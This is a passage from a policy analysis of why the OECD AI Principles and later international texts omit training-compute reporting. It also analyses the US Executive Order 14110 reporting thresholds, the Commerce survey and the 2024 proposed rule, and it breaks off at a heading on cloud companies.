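The definition of "AI knowledge" comes closest to an inventory of what AI development requires. Its examples include data, code, algorithms, models, research, know-how and training programmes (almost certainly courses for people), but not chips or computing time. Because the list only gives examples, a reader could count computing power among the "resources" that the definition mentions. However, the Recommendation uses the term "AI knowledge" only where it asks governments to encourage sharing, within the digital ecosystem under 2.2 and across borders under 2.5(b). Adding compute to the definition would therefore have encouraged the sharing of computing power without requiring developers to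 report anything.

Under Principle 1.3, on disclosure, AI actors should provide "meaningful information" for four purposes: to foster a general understanding of AI systems, make people aware when they are dealing with one, help those affected understand the outcome, and let those harmed by it challenge it. A compute figure does not help with the last three. Someone whose loan application an AI system has rejected needs to know which facts counted against them, not how many FLOP were used to train the system. The first purpose is broad enough to cover compute, because a developer that publishes its training compute, as Meta later did for Llama 3.1, arguably fosters a general understanding of AI systems. But the information then goes to the public, and the developer decides whether it is meaningful.

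Principle 1.4(b) comes closer to the documentation duties that some later laws impose. Under it, AI actors should ensure traceability "in relation to datasets, processes and decisions made during the AI system lifecycle", so that someone can analyse what the system did and the AI actor can respond to inquiries. Training is one of those processes, and the text doesn't specify who may inquire, so a government could cite this principle in support of a law that makes developers record their compute. But traceability is meant to help people find out why a system produced a certain outcome, usually after something has gone wrong, whereas a regulator collects compute figures to identify which models deserve attention beforehand.

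Computing power fits most naturally under Recommendation 2.2, under which governments should foster access to a digital ecosystem that includes "digital technologies and infrastructure". Large computers are plainly infrastructure. Other OECD work from the period supports this reading. In November 2018, the month of the expert group's second meeting, Nolan (2018) treated high-performance computing as a matter of access and awareness in an OECD chapter on new production technologies. Wyckoff's slides paraphrase 2.2 as "accessible AI ecosystems".

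The fullest evidence comes from the OECD's book *Artificial Intelligence in Society*, published in June 2019, a month after the adoption. Its executive summary names computing power, together with machine learning and large datasets, as a cause of recent progress in AI. Its chapter *Public policy considerations* (2019) discusses the growing demand for compute under the heading of enabling a digital ecosystem, which closely matches the title of 2.2. The chapter cites Japan's spending of more than $120 million a year on high-performance computing for universities and public research centres, and lists access to computing capacity among the ways to help small companies. It also warns that a few companies and nations hold most of the computing power, which it treats as a problem of inequality. The OECD in 2019 thus regarded compute mainly as something that too few people had. A government that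 shares this view will build or subsidize computers, but has no particular need to know how much compute went into any one model.

A government might want to know how much computing power its country has. Under Recommendation 2.5(d), governments should encourage "internationally comparable metrics to measure AI research, development and deployment", and compute would have been an obvious candidate. The OECD was then experimenting with other measures. *The economic landscape*, a chapter of a 2019 OECD book, describes a proposal by the OECD and the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition to measure AI through scientific publications, patents and software, especially open-source software. Statisticians can collect most of this data from public sources without asking companies for confidential figures. Measuring training compute would have required the developer's cooperation or an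 outsider's estimate.

### What people had written about compute

Drafters in 2018 could have read at least two works on compute and its consequences. In March, Tim Hwang's *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* examined how chips and their supply chains might shape AI's effects on society. OpenAI's "AI and Compute" followed in May. iTnews' *AI's compute hunger outpaces Moore's law* reported its main finding, that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every three and a half months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold.

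OpenAI used the same two estimation methods that developers use today. Its starting point was AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, which according to Synced (2018) took five to six days to train on two consumer graphics chips. OpenAI put this at 0.0058 petaFLOP/s-days. The end point was AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. These figures make it possible to compare the largest run of the time with the thresholds that governments later chose:

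0.0058 × (8.64 × 10^19) ≈ 5 × 10^17 FLOP for AlexNet

(5 × 10^17) × 300,000 ≈ 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP for AlphaGo Zero

The EU's later threshold of 10^25 FLOP was almost 70 times larger than AlphaGo Zero, the largest training run in OpenAI's analysis, and the US threshold of 10^26 was more than 600 times larger. A reporting rule with either threshold would have covered no known model when the OECD's experts met. A lower threshold could have worked, but the drafters would have had to guess how quickly it would go out of date. At the pace OpenAI measured, the largest run would have reached 10^25 FLOP about 21 months after AlphaGo Zero. *Transformative AI and Compute [Summary]*, a later analysis with data up to mid-2021, found a doubling time of 6.2 months since 2012. At that pace, the same growth would have taken a little over three years.

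People also disagreed about what the trend meant. OpenAI presented it as a reason to prepare for systems far more capable than those of the day. Among the reactions Synced collected, Will Knight of *MIT Technology Review* doubted that capabilities would always advance in step with computing power, because that would assume that progress needs only more data and more chips. Another commentator called OpenAI's view "totally backwards". Garfinkel argued in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* that the same data could just as easily support the opposite conclusion about how soon very capable systems would arrive. One argument for this reading is that if recent progress took a 300,000-fold increase in compute, it may slow once developers can no longer afford to keep increasing it. Garfinkel revised his guest post on 9 February 2019, the same month as the expert group's last meeting.

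The OECD knew of OpenAI's estimate. *Public policy considerations* cites the 300,000-fold figure and adds that AlphaGo Zero's work on chess and Go used more computing power than the world's ten most powerful supercomputers combined. It cites both to show that developers often need expensive specialized hardware, then turns to data access.

Opinion shifted towards measuring compute soon afterwards. According to the Atlantic Council's *Computing to win*, more than a hundred experts met at Stanford University in 2019 to discuss measurement in AI policy. They agreed unanimously that growth in computing power was measurably improving what AI can do, and raised concerns about its unequal distribution. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published scaling laws that quantified the relation between compute and performance.

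In April 2020, eleven months after the OECD adopted its text, Miles Brundage and colleagues recommended in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* that one or more AI laboratories estimate the compute used in a single project in great detail and report what they learned. The trial would be voluntary and would test whether careful measurement was practical. In 2021, *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, by Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark, went further and argued that governments should build their own capacity to measure AI systems, with an emphasis on what the systems can do and how they affect society. Clark had been a member of the OECD expert group that helped to scope the principles, though his support for government monitoring in 2021 doesn't show what he argued in 2018.

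The OECD took up compute measurement in 2021, when it announced a task force to collect consistent data on how much AI computing infrastructure each country has and how much it invests (OECD, 2021). VentureBeat's *Why the OECD wants to calculate the AI compute needs* reported that Clark would be a member. The resulting report, *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence*, is a planning guide that the committee approved in December 2022. The OECD introduced it by saying that no country had data on its national AI compute capacity, and called this a "policy blind-spot" that could put economic goals at risk. More than three years after the Recommendation, the OECD was still looking at compute in terms of each country's supply. A government could use such data to learn whether its universities and companies have enough computers, but not who was training the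 largest models.

### Possible reasons for the omission

One explanation is the expert group's mandate, which made compute reporting less likely to come up but didn't rule it out. The committee asked for principles that would foster trust in AI and encourage people to adopt it, and the preamble to the Recommendation refers to preserving "economic incentives to innovate" and making trustworthiness a competitive advantage. A duty to report large training runs does little for adoption, since most companies and public bodies that consider using AI never train a large model. However, Principle 1.4 states that AI systems should not pose unreasonable safety risks, even under misuse, and the World Government Summit's *AIGO expert group meeting in partnership with OECD* describes the group's purpose as helping people both to maximize the benefits of AI and to minimize its risks. A member who believed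 that large training runs were dangerous could have argued for reporting within those terms.

The focus on uses and affected people better explains why the Recommendation has no compute reporting. *Public policy considerations* judges risk by what a system decides and for whom. It says an algorithm that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend has a greater potential impact than one that recommends news, and it suggests that restaurant recommendations need no elaborate accountability. Training compute would have been a poor measure of this risk. A statistical model for scoring prisoners can run on an ordinary computer, while the system with the most training compute in OpenAI's analysis played a board game. Compute was therefore nearly irrelevant to anyone concerned mainly with unfair or unexplained decisions. This explanation closely fits the wording of principles 1.3 and 1.4, which both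 call for information that helps people understand or question a particular outcome. It is still an inference, since the drafters may have chosen that wording without considering compute.

The Recommendation's non-binding form is a weaker explanation, because the OECD still expects adherents to do their best to implement it. The OECD can also adopt Decisions, which bind every member that does not abstain, but the committee chose a Recommendation before the experts met. The committee also wanted a text "flexible enough to stand the test of time". The OECD adopted its privacy guidelines in 1980 and first updated them in 2013, and any threshold in FLOP would have become outdated much faster. This is a good reason to leave out a number, but the drafters could have recommended in general terms that large developers tell governments about the resources they use for training. Recommendation 2.5(d)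 is similarly general, since it calls for comparable metrics and leaves the choice of metrics to others.

There is little evidence that companies kept compute reporting out of the Recommendation, although they would have borne the burden of reporting and had people in the group. Business's advisory body had four of the 55 seats and a few of the invited experts worked for companies, but governments had a clear majority. The committee of governments also wrote and approved the final draft. More importantly, companies could have opposed compute reporting only if someone had proposed it, and nothing in the published membership list, the background note or the unions' account of the first meeting suggests that anyone did.

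This lack of a proposal is probably the simplest explanation, and it fits the focus on uses. The expert group could draw on a large body of existing principles. The OECD's *AI policies and initiatives*, also part of the 2019 book, lists 26 sets of guidelines from companies, governments, researchers and unions, including Google, Intel and Japan's communications ministry. The common themes it identifies range from human rights and non-discrimination to skills, accountability and measurement, but do not include computing power. The chapter mentions computing power only as something countries need in order to compete. A summary of themes can leave out an idea that appears in only one or two documents, so this does not prove that nobody had suggested compute reporting. But a drafter who wanted it would have found little to copy. The drafter would have had to decide what to count, above what amount,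 when developers should report and to which authority, and then persuade dozens of governments in under six months. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues were still asking laboratories to test whether they could measure compute precisely.

The remaining explanation is that the evidence linking compute to AI's abilities came too late. In 2018, compute had clearly grown, but researchers disputed whether this growth predicted what AI would be able to do, and no one had yet published the scaling laws for language models. The largest known training run had produced a program with a narrow skill, so officials had little reason to see compute as a sign of general and possibly dangerous abilities. This helps explain why compute reporting had so few advocates in 2019, but it can't be the whole explanation. Governments revised the Recommendation in early May 2024, after the United States had adopted a compute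 threshold and EU negotiators had agreed on one, and the revised text still does not recommend compute reporting.

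## International instruments after 2019, including the OECD revision of 2024

After 2019, governments could have put compute reporting into several international texts. They revised the OECD Recommendation in May 2024, and also adopted principles at the G20, a recommendation at UNESCO, and a treaty at the Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU. In 2023, the G7 issued voluntary guidance for companies, the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, and the OECD later built a questionnaire around it. AI companies made their own commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

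None of these texts recommends or requires that developers report their training compute, and none sets a compute threshold. Those that mention computing discuss it only as a resource to share, an environmental concern or equipment to protect.

| Text | Legal force | How it treats computing |
|---|---|---|
| G20 AI Principles, 2019 | Not binding | As part of the infrastructure that governments should foster |
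| UNESCO Recommendation, 2021 | Not binding | As infrastructure, and as an environmental cost |
| G7 Hiroshima code, 2023 | Voluntary for companies | As equipment to protect |
| Revised OECD Recommendation, 2024 | Not binding | As a resource to develop and share |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Voluntary for companies | No mention |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Binding on states that ratify it | No mention |
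| OECD questionnaire on the Hiroshima code, 2025 and 2026 | Voluntary for companies | As equipment to protect, and as an environmental cost |

### What the OECD changed in May 2024

The 2019 Recommendation instructed the OECD's digital policy committee to report on it within five years. In the resulting report, dated 24 April 2024, the OECD (2024) drew on a database of 1,020 policy initiatives in 70 jurisdictions and on a questionnaire sent to government delegates in December 2023. The OECD found the Recommendation fit for purpose overall and suggested changes, most of them small, to all ten provisions. Ministers adopted the revision on 3 May.

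The clearest change for computing is in Recommendation 2.2, on the digital ecosystem that governments should foster. The revised OECD text replaces "digital technologies and infrastructure" with a list that includes data, AI technologies and "computational and connectivity infrastructure". The old wording already covered large computers, so the revision mentions computing infrastructure explicitly, but governments should still develop it and give people access to it, as before.

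Half of the 46 adherents to the OECD AI Principles, as well as the EU, had already reported policies on AI computing and research infrastructure. Finland and Japan, among others, were supporting high-performance computing. Canada, Israel and the United States were improving access for researchers and startups, and South Korea was investing in its own supply of AI chips. The OECD advised adherents to continue this work and to base their plans on an assessment of national capacity and needs. Few had made such an assessment. The OECD gave two examples, from Canada in 2020 and the United Kingdom in 2023, which both looked at the digital infrastructure that research needs.

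The same report treats computing as an environmental burden because training and running AI systems takes energy and water. Ministers added "environmental sustainability" to Principle 1.1 and "sustainable" to the description of the ecosystem in Principle 2.2. A government acting on these additions might collect energy figures from data centres, but it could not easily estimate training compute from them. The same training run uses less electricity on more efficient chips, and a data centre's consumption also includes running finished models for customers.

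The 2024 revision added a passage to paragraph (c) of Principle 1.5, on accountability, under which AI actors should manage risks in cooperation, where appropriate, with "suppliers of AI knowledge and AI resources". The Recommendation does not define AI resources, but the OECD's report gives hardware providers, investors, rights holders and research institutions as examples of such suppliers. A cloud company that rents out chips would presumably count too.

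The cooperation in 1.5(c) is among businesses and their users, and does not include reporting training runs to an authority. A cloud company could follow 1.5(c) by helping a developer protect a model against theft. A government that wanted cloud companies to report their largest customers could cite 1.5(c) as a reason to involve suppliers, but would have to create the reporting duty in its own law.

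Ministers also specified more closely what AI actors should disclose under Principle 1.3. AI actors should now foster a general understanding of AI systems that includes their "capabilities and limitations". People affected by a system's output should be able to learn, where feasible and useful, about the sources of the data or input behind it. Training compute could have been included in the first addition as a rough indicator of capability, but the drafters chose to have companies describe capabilities directly. Ministers moved the duty to ensure traceability from the principle on safety to the one on accountability, because the OECD had concluded that traceability applies to all the principles. This slightly strengthens the case for making developers keep records of training, though the Recommendation still does not specify which records.

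By 2024, unlike in 2019, the OECD must have been aware of the risks of the most advanced models. Its report links a new paragraph in Principle 1.4, on overriding, repairing or shutting down systems that behave in undesired ways, to discussion of humans losing control of AI at the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The report also covers the US order of 2023 and the EU's AI Act, but doesn't mention a compute threshold in either account. It summarizes the US order's obligations for companies as "various requirements for AI developers", and its account of the AI Act deals mainly with high-risk uses and transparency.

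The review's limited purpose is a better explanation for the absence of compute reporting. The OECD was looking for additions to provisions it considered sound, and recommending that governments collect figures on training runs would have been a larger step than anything else in the revision. Adherents' main difficulty was that the principles were too general to put into practice easily, and they asked the OECD for guidelines, training and technical standards. Some wanted it to examine how well the principles fit frontier models, and several thought regulation would also be needed. On that view, compute reporting belongs in national law, where the United States had put it and the EU was about to. This explanation is an inference from the adherents' answers and does not show that anyone considered compute reporting and decided against it.

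The committee must report on the Recommendation again by May 2029, five years after the revision, and at least every ten years after that. The OECD can act sooner if governments agree. For example, the Council updated the definition of an AI system in November 2023, about six months before it received the first five-year report.

### Counting a country's computing capacity

The revised Recommendation instructs the digital policy committee to further develop its measurement of AI, and the OECD already measures computing capacity. Its 2023 blueprint for national compute planning, which grew out of the task force announced in 2021, has three parts. Capacity is how much AI computing a country has available and uses. Effectiveness depends on whether the country has the skilled people, policies and access arrangements to use it well. Resilience covers security, sovereignty and sustainability. The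 blueprint also reviews the indicators and proxy measures governments could use and the obstacles to comparing countries.

One workable substitute is the cloud region, a physical hub where a cloud provider keeps hardware it rents to customers. The OECD's *AI Compute* explains that an OECD expert group identifies the major providers' regions from public data, adds up their AI computing capabilities by location, and sorts economies by how much public cloud computing for AI is available in each. Ministers in the Global Partnership on AI, an OECD-supported intergovernmental initiative, have welcomed OECD plans to add live data on compute capacity to the partnership's evidence.

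This method works well for finding out whether researchers and companies in a country can rent AI chips nearby, but it is much less useful for finding large training runs. The OECD assigns computing capacity to the country where the machines are located, whereas a reporting duty falls on the company that trains the model. If a French developer rents chips in Sweden, the capacity counts as Swedish. The method also misses clusters that developers own and keep for themselves, like the one on which Meta trained Llama 3.1, because they are not part of the public cloud.

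Even an exact count of every chip in a country would only set an upper limit on training. Suppose that a country has 100,000 H100s and that they run all year at 40% of their peak speed:

100,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP

That is enough to train about 12 models with 10^26 FLOP each, or about 120 with 10^25. But the owners could also use the chips for other work and do no large training runs at all. To find out how the chips are used, a government needs information from the companies that own or use the machines. Reports on large clusters would improve on the OECD's method by naming the owners and including private machines, but they would still cover only capacity.

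In its advice to a United Nations advisory body in March 2024, the OECD treated access to computing and the monitoring of AI as separate subjects. When asked how to share access to computing more fairly, the OECD (2024) cited its own blueprint. The UN body had also proposed schemes to verify that AI systems comply with international law, which it expected to take more than three years to set up. For these, the OECD suggested standards and certification, and pointed to its guidance on responsible business conduct. It did not suggest using compute figures to check compliance, although the US order had been in force for five months.

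### G20, UNESCO, Council of Europe and Seoul

G20 leaders welcomed the G20 AI Principles in June 2019, a month after the OECD adopted its Recommendation. The principles come from the OECD text, so they contain the same general reference to infrastructure and no provision on training compute. The G20 supported the five principles for AI actors but only took note of the five recommendations to governments, which include the one on infrastructure. The G20 principles mainly extended the OECD's ideas to countries such as China and India, which had not adhered to the Recommendation.

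UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, from November 2021, also repeats the OECD's wording on infrastructure almost unchanged. It goes further on the environment, recommending that states and companies assess the carbon footprint and energy consumption of AI systems over their lifecycle, and that states ensure AI actors favour methods that need less data, energy and other resources. A developer making this assessment might well add up its chip hours, which it could also use to estimate training compute. But the purpose is to reduce environmental damage, and UNESCO does not ask developers to report the number of operations used in training to an authority.

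The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the only treaty among these texts. The OECD described it to the UN as binding on signatories, though a state takes on the obligations when it ratifies the treaty. States that join must address risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must ensure that people can challenge decisions in which AI played a significant part. This focus is similar to that of the OECD Recommendation, and the convention does not require compute reporting either. Its omission from a binding text supports the earlier conclusion that the Recommendation's non-binding form does little to explain the omission there.

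The convention places its reporting duty on governments, which must periodically tell a conference of the parties what they have done to carry out the treaty. Each state can choose whether to pass a compute reporting law as one of its measures against risk, and a state that did so would presumably mention the law in its report.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies accepted at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, deal with the kind of model that compute thresholds are designed to find. The companies promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They can define these thresholds by what the model can do, its estimated risk, the safeguards in place or where people will use it, rather than by amounts of compute. These measures are the closest to harm, and each company chooses its own. An authority cannot use them to draw up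 a list of models to examine, as it can with a fixed number of FLOP.

The companies also promised to be open about how they carry out the commitments and, where appropriate, to give trusted parties such as their home governments details that they cannot make public. A developer could disclose its training compute to a government this way, but the commitments do not require it to.

### The Hiroshima questionnaire

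Of these texts, the G7's Hiroshima code came closest to producing an international reporting system for AI developers. The code contains 11 actions for organizations that develop "the most advanced AI systems", a category the G7 did not tie to any amount of compute. In 2024, the G7 called on the OECD to find ways to monitor whether companies apply the code, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD launched a questionnaire for this purpose on 7 February 2025. According to the *Reporting Framework* of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the first published responses, in April, came from 19 companies. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* counts 25 reports in the whole first round.

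The first version of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* has 39 questions in seven sections. The OECD does not ask how much compute a company used for training, how many chips it has or how fast its clusters are. One question mentions servers, in the context of securing model weights (a model's trained parameters) and other valuable assets. Another is about research or investment to reduce environmental risks, and a company might mention energy use in its answer. The OECD does ask whether companies provide information about the sources of their training data. Companies can also describe other technical documentation they publish, and could include a compute figure there.

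The OECD released its *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organizations from seven countries. This second version replaces many of the open questions with checkboxes, but it still has no question on training compute. One checkbox covers restrictions on physical access to servers and GPUs, and "computational efficiency" appears as an example of environmental research. A question about thresholds for severe risk gives a model's capabilities and the severity of harm as examples. The OECD does ask for some figures, since it invites companies to estimate the staff time and annual expense of their compliance work.

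The new format could easily have included a question about training compute without adding work for anyone but model developers. Respondents now identify themselves as model developers, application developers or deployers (organizations that put AI systems into use), and each question is marked for the groups it concerns. The question about sources of training data, for example, is marked for model developers.

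The OECD revised the framework to attract more respondents, especially small and medium-sized companies. Its press release describes an extension "beyond large model developers" to the wider range of organizations that build or use AI (OECD, 2026). By the launch, more than 50 organizations had pledged to complete the new version. The list published the next day includes OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI, as well as the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school, but not Google, Anthropic or Meta (OECD, 2026). Most of the organizations listed have probably never trained a model close to 10^25 FLOP, so as the framework grows, the developers whose compute would interest a regulator make up a smaller share of participants.

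Version 2.0 also takes up two commitments from the AI Impact Summit held in New Delhi in 2026. Under the first, companies publish anonymized statistics on how people use AI, to help measure its economic effects. Under the second, they test their models in more languages and cultural settings. Both commitments produce information about models in use, not about the resources that went into training them. A paper for the same summit by the ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, does discuss computing, but it defines "AI compute" to include data centres, supply chains and the electricity grid with its carbon intensity (ITU, 2026). That scope suits environmental accounting but is far too broad for counting the operations in one training run. Neither the summit commitments nor the new questionnaire brought compute reporting into international practice.

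A question on compute would not have been enough to change that, because companies take part in the framework voluntarily and being listed as a participant does not certify that they comply with the code. The OECD publishes the answers under each company's name, so it instructs companies in its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* to leave out confidential or proprietary data. A developer that regards its training compute as a trade secret would have to leave such a question blank.

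## The United States reporting order of 2023 and its withdrawal

While governments were leaving compute reporting out of their international texts, the United States made it compulsory. President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 instructed the Secretary of Commerce to collect information from developers of the largest AI models and owners of the largest computing clusters, and to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report certain foreign customers. The Commerce Department sent one mandatory survey and proposed two sets of rules, but neither set appears to have taken effect.

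### What companies had to report

The developer's duty applied to "dual-use foundation models", which the order defined as models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of uses. The definition covered only those that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

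A company could not have applied this definition to a training run it was still planning, so the order set interim reporting thresholds, measured in computing operations, to apply until the Commerce Department chose its own.

| Who reports | What they report | Interim limit |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Current and planned training, and its protection; who owns and holds the model weights, and how they protect them; results of safety tests | More than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences |
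| Cluster owners | The cluster's existence, location and total computing power | 10^20 operations per second in one data centre, with a network faster than 100 Gbit/s |
| US cloud companies (under rules still to come) | The foreign customer's identity and the existence of the training run | More than 10^26 operations, on a cluster that meets the limit above |

Developers did not have to state how much compute they used. Reporting a training run showed the government that the run exceeded 10^26 operations, but not by how much. Only cluster owners had to report a figure, which was their cluster's computing capacity. Commerce could have asked developers for the amount they used, since the order entitled it to "information, reports, or records" about training.

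The safety results were to come from red-team tests, in which experts deliberately look for a system's flaws. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, developers had to report the results of any tests they had already run on four subjects: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. Section 4.2 did not require developers to test a model, delay it or change it.

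The limits counted integer operations as well as floating-point ones. Otherwise, a developer could have stayed below them by training a model partly with whole-number arithmetic.

### How the model and cluster limits fit together

The two main limits are linked by the time a large cluster needs to train a large model. A cluster at exactly the reporting limit, running at full speed, would reach the model limit in

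10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds ≈ 11.6 days.

At 40% of peak speed, about what Meta achieved with Llama 3.1, it would take

10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^20) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 29 days.

An official who learned of a new cluster at the limit would know that its owner could train a model above 10^26 operations within about a month of switching it on. Such a cluster needs about 101,000 H100 chips if the owner counts their peak speed in the 16-bit format, or about 51,000 in the faster 8-bit format. The order did not specify a format, but it referred to the "theoretical maximum" capacity for training AI, which arguably means the fastest format usable for training.

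Meta's cluster of 24,000 GPUs falls below the reporting threshold for clusters, reaching less than a quarter of the threshold speed in the 16-bit format and less than half in the 8-bit format. Llama 3.1 405B was also below the threshold for models, so neither reporting duty would have applied to one of the largest training runs for which the developer has published details.

A cluster below the limit can still train a model above 10^26 operations if it runs for long enough. A cluster at half the limit, running at 40% of its peak speed, would take 58 days. The owner would not have to report the cluster, but the developer would have to report the training run. The cluster duty thus gave early warning of where someone could train a very large model quickly, and the developer duty was supposed to cover slower runs as well.

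The cluster duty was almost useless for biological models, because they could reach their limit of 10^23 operations on clusters too small to report. A cluster at the reporting limit would perform that many operations in less than 17 minutes at full speed. A more realistic setup of 100 H100s running at 40% of peak would take a month. At the rental price of $1.80 an hour per chip that Heim and Koessler assumed, this would cost about $130,000, which a university laboratory might be able to afford. The general limit kept small developers out of scope, but the biological limit could have included some of them, and the government would have depended on them to know about the rule and come forward.

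The order also counted machines as one cluster only if they were in the same data centre. A company with two linked sites, each capable of 6 × 10^19 operations per second, could have trained one model across both without owning a reportable cluster.

### The Defense Production Act

Biden based the reporting duties for developers and cluster owners on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives the president powers to ensure that American industry can supply the national defence. One provision allows the president to require reports and records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony where necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. This provision expressly covers studies of whether US industry can support the national defence. A 2012 executive order had passed the power to the Commerce Department, which delegated it to its Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau already used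 it to survey industries about topics such as their supply chains, finances and research.

Commerce set out its legal argument in a proposed rule published in September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). It said that makers of aircraft, tanks, satellites and cybersecurity software already use AI models, and that dual-use foundation models could make these products work in more environments and against more kinds of attack. Because other countries are pursuing the same advantage, it argued, American defence companies will need such models to compete. Commerce concluded that the government has to know how many companies are building these models, or own the hardware to do so, before it can decide whether to support the models' development.

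This argument is sound for counting developers and clusters, and it extends fairly easily to safety tests and security, because the armed forces can't rely on a model that behaves unpredictably or that an enemy could manipulate. It is weaker for tests of whether a model would help a terrorist make a biological weapon, because misuse by outsiders has little to do with supplying the armed forces. The Commerce Department replied that the results would show whether the defence industry needs investment to counteract such dangers.

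The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, describes the executive order as a response to broad concerns about societal harms, including algorithmic discrimination and job losses, and points out that section 4.2 draws its authority from a Cold War law on national defence. That contrast is weaker for section 4.2 itself, whose reporting requirements covered weapons, cyberattacks, model theft and self-replication, but not discrimination or employment. The law's definition of national defence also includes homeland security and "any directly related activity", which gives the government considerable discretion in applying it.

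The length of the reporting duty is harder to justify. A study of an industry normally ends, but the order required information "on an ongoing basis", and Commerce planned to collect it every quarter for as long as a company remained above the limits. Commerce called this an ongoing assessment of the AI industry. A court might have accepted that description, but the revocation removed the main reason to challenge it.

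### The survey of January 2024

The order gave Commerce 90 days to start collecting information. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. The survey covered the subjects listed in section 4.2. Companies therefore had to report at least once before Commerce had written any permanent rule.

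The companies' answers are not public. The Defense Production Act bars the government from publishing such information unless the president determines that withholding it would be contrary to the national defence. When Commerce described the survey in September 2024, it did not say how many companies had received it, who they were or whether any had reported a training run above 10^26 operations.

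The closest thing to a public result is Commerce's estimate, in the same document, that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the limits for models and clusters. The range still included zero nearly eight months after the survey, perhaps because Commerce kept it wide to protect confidential answers or because some companies had reported only plans. Commerce noted that the model limit was higher than the training compute of "all or virtually all models in use", so few of the answers can have been about finished models above 10^26.

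### The proposed rule of September 2024

Commerce had surveyed only companies it already knew about, and a single survey goes out of date. On 11 September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have required companies to report without first being contacted. Notices would have been due on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, each covering activities planned for the following six months. A September training run already planned by April would have appeared in both the April and July notices.

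A company's first notice would only have had to identify the training run or cluster. The bureau would then have sent questions about training, weights, safety tests and other risks, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. The company would have had 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven to clarify an unclear one. A company that had reported an activity and had nothing further to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop filing.

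Under a quarterly schedule, a company can decide on a training run and finish it before the next report is due. A developer that decided on 16 April to start a run immediately would not have had to report it until 15 July, and its detailed answers might not have arrived until mid-August. On a cluster at the reporting threshold, the training could have finished by mid-May. Starting so quickly is unlikely for a run that costs tens of millions of dollars, since companies plan the budget and reserve the chips in advance. It becomes more likely as clusters grow, because a cluster ten times larger could finish the same run in three days.

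#### Who was covered

The rule would have applied to "covered U.S. persons", meaning US citizens and permanent residents, organizations established under US law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. Universities and research centres would have counted as companies. The rule would have covered American developers even when they trained abroad, but not foreign developers working entirely outside the United States.

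Commerce expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year across all respondents. If 15 companies had to report, each would spend about 330 hours, or two months of one person's work. At an assumed $200 an hour, the total would be $1 million a year. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a single run of 10^26 operations costs $70 million. But the 5,000 hours is Commerce's own estimate, and the cost of reporting would have depended heavily on how many follow-up questions the bureau asked.

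#### What changed in the definitions

The proposal's definition of a cluster dropped the order's condition that all the machines be in one data centre, and raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 Gbit/s. Both definitions required the machines to be "transitively connected", so that if one machine is linked to a second and the second to a third, all three belong to the same cluster. Under the new definition, the company in the earlier example, with two sites of 6 × 10^19 operations per second each, would have had to report them if a fast enough network joined them. The order would have covered an owner whose network ran at 200 Gbit/s, but the proposed rule would not. Commerce did not explain either change, though it invited comments on the new definition.

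Commerce also specified that owners should calculate peak speed "without sparsity". Sparsity, a feature of some chips, skips certain zeros in a calculation and can double the advertised speed. A multiplication followed by an addition would count as two operations, as usual.

The order and the rule were less clear about how to count several stages of training. The order applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, which suggests adding up all of a model's training. The rule applied to "any AI model training run" above that amount and defined training to include both pre-training and fine-tuning. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 2 × 10^25 for reasoning training. The total exceeds the limit but neither stage does alone, so the developer could have argued that these were two runs. Because reasoning training was growing quickly, this ambiguity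 could have mattered within a year or two.

The proposed reporting duty did not include the 10^23 threshold for biological models because Commerce planned to cover those models in a separate survey. Commerce's estimate that at most 15 companies would have to report, all of them "well-resourced technology companies", therefore does not account for the laboratories that the lower threshold might have reached.

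#### The response

Commerce allowed one month for comments and asked in particular about the quarterly schedule, the storage of sensitive information, and the thresholds. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the rule would guard against abuses that could undermine global security while still fostering innovation. Omaar (2024) objected to the use of computing thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank.

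The objection that compute is a poor guide to danger is weaker against this rule than against one that requires costly safeguards for every model above a limit. Under the proposal, a developer that crossed the limit would have sent a short notice and then answered questions about the particular model. This is close to Heim and Koessler's recommendation to use compute as a first filter. A dangerous model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations would still have gone unreported.

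### The proposal for cloud companies

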